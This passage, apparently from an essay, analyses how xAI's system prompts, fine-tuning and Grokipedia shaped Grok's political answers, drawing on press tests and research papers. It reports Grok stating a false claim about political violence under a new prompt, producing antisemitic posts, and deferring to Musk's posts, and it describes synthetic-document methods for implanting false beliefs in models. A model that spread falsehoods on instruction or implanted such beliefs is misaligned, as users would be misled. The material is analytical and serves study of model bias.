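How much the circularity matters depends on the question. There is hardly any for election rules, because the state itself sets the deadlines. Political killings are also hard to miscount, and Cato, which opposes the Trump administration's crackdown on the left but disagrees with the left on economics, reaches the same conclusion as CSIS and the Justice Department's researchers. The objection is strongest for breaking news and new scientific disputes, where there are few independent sources. To show that the consensus Grok repeated on political violence was wrong, Musk would have needed a better count, and he didn't offer one.

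### Whether training for truth pushes a model left

Accuracy could also affect Grok's slant indirectly, if rewarding true statements made a model favour left-wing opinions. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, rather than to follow people's preferences. They used four datasets: school science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions, and 4,000 simple truths and falsehoods that other AI models had written.

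The researchers then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-wing and a right-wing view on the same topic. The left-wing statements got higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of four datasets and three model sizes. The lean usually increased with model size. It was strong on labour unions but reversed on taxes and the death penalty, so the result doesn't support a general claim that "the truth is left-wing".

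The researchers checked whether the models leaned left because the truthfulness data contained political material. Such material made up only about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. They also checked whether false statements and right-wing ones shared some feature of wording, such as more negatives, by training a very simple model that used only three-word sequences. This model leaned the same way as the large models on the AI-written facts, so wording may explain the result for that dataset, but it didn't explain the results for the other three.

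The experiment has two more problems. GPT-3.5 wrote all the political statements, and it may have made the left-wing ones sound more like a textbook. More importantly, the lean might have existed before any training on truth. Fulay and colleagues started from Pythia, whose pretraining data leaned left, and Christian and colleagues found that reward models can inherit values from the language models they are built from. The experiment needs a second set of reward models, built from Pythia for an unrelated purpose such as preferring short sentences. If they leaned left too, training on truth would explain little of the lean. Fulay and colleagues left comparisons with other training goals to future work.

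The effect can't be very strong for Grok, because xAI was rewarding correct answers when it trained Grok 4, and its later models still moved to the right of their rivals on several issues.

### Why a selective false belief is hard to instil

xAI might have wanted a model that was accurate except on the few facts that Musk disputed. Experiments on implanted beliefs give some idea of how difficult that would be. In the most effective method, an AI model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and the developer continues training on them.

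*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) tested how firmly models hold such beliefs. The tests checked whether a model applied the false claim to related questions, whether it stood by the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembled that for genuine knowledge. Putting the claim in a prompt or editing a few weights produced only shallow belief. Training on synthetic documents often produced beliefs that behaved like real knowledge, but claims that contradicted basic facts about the world remained brittle. Stating the claim directly and consistently across the documents mattered much more than realistic writing or credible sources.

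So developers can implant many false beliefs, but those that clash with what the model already knows are harder to implant. A belief that Grok holds only because of its instructions would be weaker still. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model to accept whatever facts appeared in a marked part of its system prompt, using 200 to 500 documents for each fact. It believed those facts more firmly than an ordinary model did, but it gave way when users pushed back over several messages. Models each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact resisted this pressure better. This weakness would soon show on X, where people argue with Grok in public.

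The claim that the left has killed more people than the right since 2016 would conflict with much of what Grok learned in training. The El Paso shooting alone killed more people than all the left-wing attacks in the CSIS data for that decade. A user could ask Grok to list the deadliest attacks and add up the victims, and the total would contradict the claim. To prevent that, xAI would have to change what Grok had learned about each major attack, and a live search could still bring up the real figures. Musk's plan to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" was extravagant, but it was closer to the method that works than adding a few examples or instructions would have been.

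An obscure claim, such as that a little-known official once took a bribe, would be much easier to implant because it has few connections to anything else. Opinions are also easier to change. xAI could make Grok favour stricter border controls without contradicting any fact Grok had learned about migration.

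## What xAI's prompt changes and Grokipedia show about the cause

xAI changed Grok several times in 2025 after complaints from Musk, and each change was a rough experiment on where the mainstream answers came from. If new instructions change an answer while the trained model stays the same, then instructions matter for that answer. Whatever survives the change must come from somewhere else, such as training or live search.

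Even if an instruction to be politically incorrect pushes Grok to the right, that doesn't mean an earlier instruction was keeping it on the left. Testing whether the system prompt caused the mainstream answers requires removing the prompt. In an analysis published in September 2025, The New York Times tested Grok both with the politically incorrect instruction and without the system prompt.

### The New York Times test

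The reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, they sent the questions through the developer interface, each time with a system prompt that xAI had used on X at a particular date. This recreated the behaviour of earlier versions of the public chatbot. They also put the questions to the version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, without those prompts.

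By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage FlowingData quotes. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* adds that the gap between the two groups of topics had widened.

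One of the questions, which Musk had complained about in June, was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" under the 16 May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". That is false by every count that covers the period. So a few words of instruction could produce a wrong answer to a factual question, even though Grok had learned plenty of evidence against that answer.

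Without xAI's prompts, Grok's answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. xAI's instructions therefore can't have been the source of the mainstream answers. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant was a deliberate editorial choice, which is true of the slant that xAI added.

The Times test measured only the effect of the prompt. Web text, raters and the outputs of rival models all act through the model's weights, which the Times didn't change. The results therefore can't show which of the three mattered most, or what would have happened if xAI had retrained the model instead of giving it new instructions.

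The reconstruction may also differ from what people saw on X. With the May prompt, the reconstructed Grok dodged the question about violence, but on 17 June the live chatbot answered it plainly, naming the right. xAI might have edited the prompt in between. The live chatbot could also search the web and read the thread it was replying to, and either could have supplied the statistics that the reconstruction said it lacked.

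#### Why some answers moved left

The overall shift to the right was less clear-cut than "more than half" suggests. If 14 of the 41 answers moved left, at most 27 moved right. If each answer were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and a smaller majority would be more likely still. The division by topic, with economic questions on one side and social ones on the other, is harder to attribute to chance.

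The effect of a system prompt is limited by what the model has learned. As an invented example, suppose an instruction triples the odds of a conservative answer. If Grok gave that answer 40% of the time on a disputed question, the share rises to 67%, making it the usual answer. The share rises to only 6% on a question where it started at 2%. The same instruction can therefore change Grok's usual position on taxes but hardly affect its answer about vaccines.

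That doesn't explain why a third of the answers moved in the opposite direction. One untested guess is that instructions to distrust authority and think independently made Grok's answers more libertarian. A libertarian wants lower taxes and less regulation, which counts as right-wing, but may also want the state to stay out of abortion, which counts as left-wing. The guess fits the answers on discrimination less well, since many libertarians oppose anti-discrimination laws. Whatever the reason, xAI hadn't found an instruction that moved Grok's politics as a whole to the right.

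Some social answers moved left, but the one on gender moved right. On 8 July Grok answered that there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and recognised only two.

### The instructions xAI tried

The system prompt on X went through at least six states between May and mid-July 2025:

| Date | Change to the instructions | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
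| May | Don't automatically defer to mainstream authority or media | On 17 June Grok still cited Reuters and the GAO |
| 6 July | Assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased; don't avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated | Grok named the left as more violent |
| 7 July, late evening | An update brought back old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post | Grok praised Hitler |
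| After 8 July | xAI removed the old instructions and the "politically incorrect" line | Answers moved sharply left |
| 11 July | Don't blindly trust the mainstream media | Answers moved right on more than half of the questions |
| 15 July | The permission to be politically incorrect returned | |

The first row counts against the view that xAI only had to tell Grok to distrust the press. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the May prompt had already warned Grok against deferring to mainstream media. Unless xAI had dropped that warning by mid-June, Grok was "parroting legacy media" in spite of it. The July prompt went further and told Grok to assume bias.

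The antisemitic posts show that a short instruction can change Grok's output far more than intended. xAI said the faulty update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). To find the cause, the company removed parts of the instructions and watched how the output changed. It blamed the statement about not being afraid to offend and two lines that told Grok to reflect the tone of the post and to reply like a human. Those two lines have no political content, but in a thread full of hatred they led Grok to produce more of it.

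News coverage put more weight on the "politically incorrect" line of 6 July. Czopek quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, who said that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. xAI based its explanation on experiments that only it could run, but it also had a motive to blame leftover code rather than a line it had just chosen. eWeek reports that xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line but kept the one about media bias. Both accounts attribute the episode to Grok's instructions, so it is poor evidence that a mainstream filter had been hiding far-right views in Grok's weights.

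Willison noticed that the line about offending people was missing from xAI's published prompt history. Anyone who reconstructs Grok's past behaviour from published prompts may therefore miss instructions that were in force on X.

xAI also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 that week, on 9 July. When a user asked "What do you think?", the new model would reason that it had no opinions of its own and search for what Musk or xAI had posted. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI said this wasn't right for a truth-seeking AI and changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis.

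This habit could also explain the most quoted example of a successful correction. After Musk apologised for Grok's answer that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation, the chatbot began to name low fertility rates, one of his long-standing concerns (WBUR, 2025). xAI may have written an instruction that produced this answer. But if Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions, it would have found his apology and his posts about birth rates without any new instruction.

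#### Detecting a changed prompt from outside

Researchers can check whether a company has altered a chatbot's instructions even if it publishes nothing. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test to do this. They asked a model a fixed set of questions about politics or religion many times, changed the system prompt, and asked again. They converted the answers into embeddings and measured the similarity between the two batches' average embeddings. To see how much difference chance alone would produce, they repeatedly shuffled the answers between the batches and measured again. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles gave batches as dissimilar as the real ones, they concluded that the prompt had changed.

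In 50 comparisons using a real system prompt from Grok 4, the test flagged all 37 in which the prompts differed and none of the 13 in which they were the same. So xAI's prompts detectably change Grok's answers on ideological subjects. The test doesn't show the direction of the change, and it would also flag an instruction to answer in rhyme. Kröger and Barkett treat it as an open question whether anyone can reliably steer a model to a consistent ideology, and the Times's mixed results give some reason for that caution.

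### The promise to rewrite human knowledge

Musk also planned to change the training text, not just the prompts. On 21 June 2025 he wrote that xAI would use its next model to rewrite the "corpus of human knowledge", "adding missing information and deleting errors", and would then retrain on the result, as Axios reports. This would have tested the effect of changing the training text, which the Times could not test.

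Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who worked at Twitter until Musk dismissed her, told Axios that changing the training data would be "fairly expensive", but that she wouldn't put it past xAI to try. As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running it takes about two. To rewrite 10 trillion tokens, a model would have to read them and write roughly as many, which would take about 40 trillion operations per parameter. Training a model of the same size on the result would take about 60 trillion. The rewriting would therefore add about two-thirds to the computation needed for pretraining, before counting any reasoning or fact-checking. That would be expensive, but within reach of a company that can afford to train the model.

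Grok 4 can't have been the product of this plan, because it was released only 18 days after Musk announced the plan, which was to use Grok 4 itself to do the rewriting. It is unclear whether any later model was trained on a rewritten corpus. xAI's summary of the training content for Grok 4.5 mentions text written by Grok 4.3 and other models, which might include rewritten web pages, but it doesn't describe a corrected version of the whole corpus.

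The plan is also circular in a way that money wouldn't fix, because Grok learned what counts as an error from the uncorrected text. If it had learned from thousands of documents that vaccines don't cause autism, it would keep those documents and "correct" the ones that disagree, and the next Grok would be more mainstream on vaccines. To get the result Musk wanted, xAI would have to tell the rewriting model which established claims to treat as false, much as researchers do when they implant beliefs with synthetic documents.

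### Grokipedia as a trial run

Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI launched on 27 October 2025, is the closest thing to a public sample of such rewriting. Musk said that Grok looks at a source, such as a Wikipedia page, and works out what is "true, partially true or false, or missing" (Fortune (2025)). Tuquero (2025) reports in PolitiFact that Musk's team told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". Readers can suggest changes but can't make them. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Grok was proposing most of the edits as well as approving them.

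Tuquero found that Grok's articles for Grokipedia were often almost entirely lifted from Wikipedia, and that where the two differed, Grokipedia had worse sourcing and more errors. Musk commissioned Grokipedia because he considered Wikipedia an extension of legacy media, yet it repeats much of what Wikipedia's volunteers wrote. Haste may explain some of the copying, since xAI produced the first version within weeks. The copying doesn't show that Grok had checked each sentence and found it true.

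Other articles departed far from the scientific consensus. The Verge's reviewers pointed to pages that lent credibility to rejected claims about vaccines and autism, climate change, and race and intelligence. The chatbot had flatly denied the vaccine claim since 2023. Grok can evidently write against the consensus when xAI gives it a different task and instructions, so the model's adherence to the consensus can be changed.

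#### The audit of 1,394 pairs of articles

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) measured the political difference in July. It covered 1,394 people worldwide who had served in government between 2016 and 2023 and had a usable article in both encyclopedias. Political scientists had already scored these politicians' parties on nine dimensions, such as economic policy and LGBT equality. Four AI models, including Grok 4, rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in favour).

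The judges rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles as biased one way or the other, compared with 29.7% of those on Wikipedia. They differed enormously in strictness, but every one of them found Wikipedia neutral more often:

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
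| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% |

On Grokipedia, economic policy was the strongest predictor of favourable treatment. A party position one standard deviation further to the right was associated with a rating 0.22 points higher, while one standard deviation more support for LGBT equality was associated with a rating 0.10 points lower. Wikipedia's articles were slightly more favourable to politicians from parties that support LGBT equality (0.08 points) and immigration (0.04 points). The nine dimensions together explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's. Wikipedia did show some of the slant that Musk complains about, but Grok's articles showed a larger slant in the opposite direction.

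Vlahos and his co-authors took their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's own policy, which might have biased the comparison in Wikipedia's favor. To check, they deleted the definition from the prompt and reran 100 pairs, and 86% of the ratings were identical. They did not compare the ratings with those of human readers.

Grok's verdict on its own encyclopedia is the most interesting evidence about the cause. The gap of 4.4 percentage points is small, but it favors Wikipedia over the company's own product. If training had led Grok to treat Grokipedia's tone as neutral, it should have rated Wikipedia lower. Grok seems to have kept a fairly conventional idea of neutrality but departed from it when writing Grokipedia. This suggests that the instructions for writing the articles mattered more than the model's weights, although the sources Grok found could also have pulled the articles to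 the right. Vlahos and colleagues leave the cause open.

#### The study of 1,614 politicians

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, looked only at American politicians and found a different pattern. They used a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that each sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability.

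In February 2026, 89% of 572 Republicans had a biography that leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Among 590 Democrats the share was 53%, and the average change was practically zero. That looks like favouritism towards Republicans until one takes account of how conservative each politician is. In November, Koch and Posztos compared the lean of 1,022 biographies with the politicians' voting records in Congress, scored on a standard scale from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). On both encyclopedias, more conservative politicians had more conservative-sounding biographies, but the line was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. The difference between the two is roughly

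change in lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score,

which gives the following values:

| Voting score | Change in lean from Wikipedia to Grokipedia |
| --- | --- |
| −0.6 (very liberal) | −0.07 (left) |
| −0.3 | 0.00 |
| 0 | +0.07 (right) |
| +0.3 | +0.14 (right) |
| +0.6 (very conservative) | +0.20 (right) |

Grokipedia stretched the spectrum at both ends, as the study's title puts it. But the change is zero at about −0.3 rather than at the midpoint, so Grok also shifted the spectrum as a whole somewhat to the right. Koch and Posztos stress the stretching, but this shift, the constant term of 0.067, deserves as much attention because a general instruction to lean right would produce it.

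They suggest that the model may write each politician in the voice of that person's supporters. This fits other findings, such as Grok's tendency to adopt the slant of the proposal or user it is responding to. They found no sign that Grok favoured Musk's political allies. Republicans in races where his America PAC had spent at least $100,000 moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similar races without its money. With only 27 and 31 politicians in the two groups, they could have missed a modest extra shift for his candidates.

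The classifier is the study's weak point. Where Wikipedia reported that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio had signed an abortion ban, Grokipedia called him "a longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier's estimate of how likely the author was to support conservatives rose from almost 0 to almost 1. DeWine has long opposed abortion, so the phrase may only describe him. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the classifier can't distinguish describing a position from endorsing it. They also don't know whether another company's model would have stretched the spectrum in the same way.

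Across all 98,013 matched biographies, the average change in lean was only 0.002. This suggests that Grok's rewriting fell far short of converting Wikipedia wholesale to Musk's views, although most of those people weren't American politicians and many will have had no politics to distort.

Grokipedia would make little difference to a future Grok if xAI simply added it to the pretraining data. It launched with about 885,000 articles, and the politicians' articles that Vlahos and colleagues examined averaged about 15,500 words in that version. Even if every article had been that long, the total would have been about 14 billion words, less than 0.2% of a 10-trillion-token dataset. For a larger effect, xAI would have to repeat Grokipedia many times in the data or rewrite far more of the web in the same way.

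### The cheap method that works

Fine-tuning can still move a language model to the right. In early 2023 Rozado, whose questionnaire later placed Grok-1 on the left, fine-tuned one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on right-leaning answers. The result, which he called RightWingGPT, scored on the right in political tests, and he put the computing cost at less than $300. For a 2024 paper he moved a newer OpenAI model in both directions, and Koch and Posztos cite that work as evidence that fine-tuning can shift a model's leaning.

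That is a serious objection to any claim that Grok stayed mainstream because xAI couldn't overcome the effects of its training text. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects remain after someone removes the prompt. It also needs far less data than pretraining. If one researcher could do this for a few hundred dollars, xAI could certainly have done it in 2025.

RightWingGPT, however, was a demonstration that only had to give conservative answers to political questions. It didn't have to handle a million hostile users, pass science tests or stay accurate about vaccines. Gab's Arya, which was meant for everyday use, often gave one-sidedly left-leaning answers despite its conservative design. Changing everything a model writes seems to take more work than changing its declared opinions, which is easy.

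### Why xAI might not have done the same

One possible reason is that xAI didn't want a right-wing model. Musk's stated goal was neutrality, and xAI ran a tutoring project under that name and told Grok in a July 2025 prompt not to copy his beliefs. These facts are on record, but it is conjecture that the goal kept xAI from making Grok right-wing. Other instructions from the same month make it hard to believe that neutrality was the only aim.

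xAI may also have worried about accuracy. It was training Grok 4 on problems with checkable answers and promoting it as truth-seeking, and examples that taught it to deny well-established facts could have damaged its reasoning on related subjects. This is conjecture too. It is also a reason to leave the facts alone, not the opinions, since a model can favour lower taxes without getting worse at physics.

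A third possible reason for putting the slant in the prompt is commercial customers. A bank that uses Grok to summarise documents has no use for a chatbot with strong views on gender. With the slant in the prompt, xAI could sell businesses a fairly neutral model and offer a more combative one on X. Fine-tuning would have changed both products unless xAI maintained two sets of weights. The Times's test documented the difference between the two products, but no public statement gives this as the motive. Some customers might pay for the slant. Fox News reported that Grok answered yes when asked whether Trump was right to authorise the 2026 strike on Iran, while Gemini and Claude gave no definite answer. It also reported that the podcast host Katie Miller presented this as a reason for the military to use Grok.

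Alternatively, xAI's engineers may have been busy with other work. In a post collected by Backlist, Musk announced that a new base model, V9-Medium, had finished training with "a lot of Cursor data", which comes from a programming tool. xAI also neglected Grokipedia, its most ambitious project against mainstream sources. Lawfare found that decisions on suggested edits fell to almost nothing after 25 April 2026 and that 13,002 suggestions were waiting for review. Updates resumed only in September. These facts show where some of xAI's effort went, but it is again conjecture that coding work displaced political fine-tuning, especially since fine-tuning costs so little.

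xAI may also have done it after all, only later and without an announcement. Grok 4.3's positions on migration and gender in 2026, which showed up on the developer interface, are roughly what fine-tuning on those topics would produce, and Grok 4.7's preference for Republicans in the midterms might have a similar origin, although its searches offer another explanation. The way to find out is to repeat the Times's test on these newer models, with and without xAI's prompts and with search switched off.
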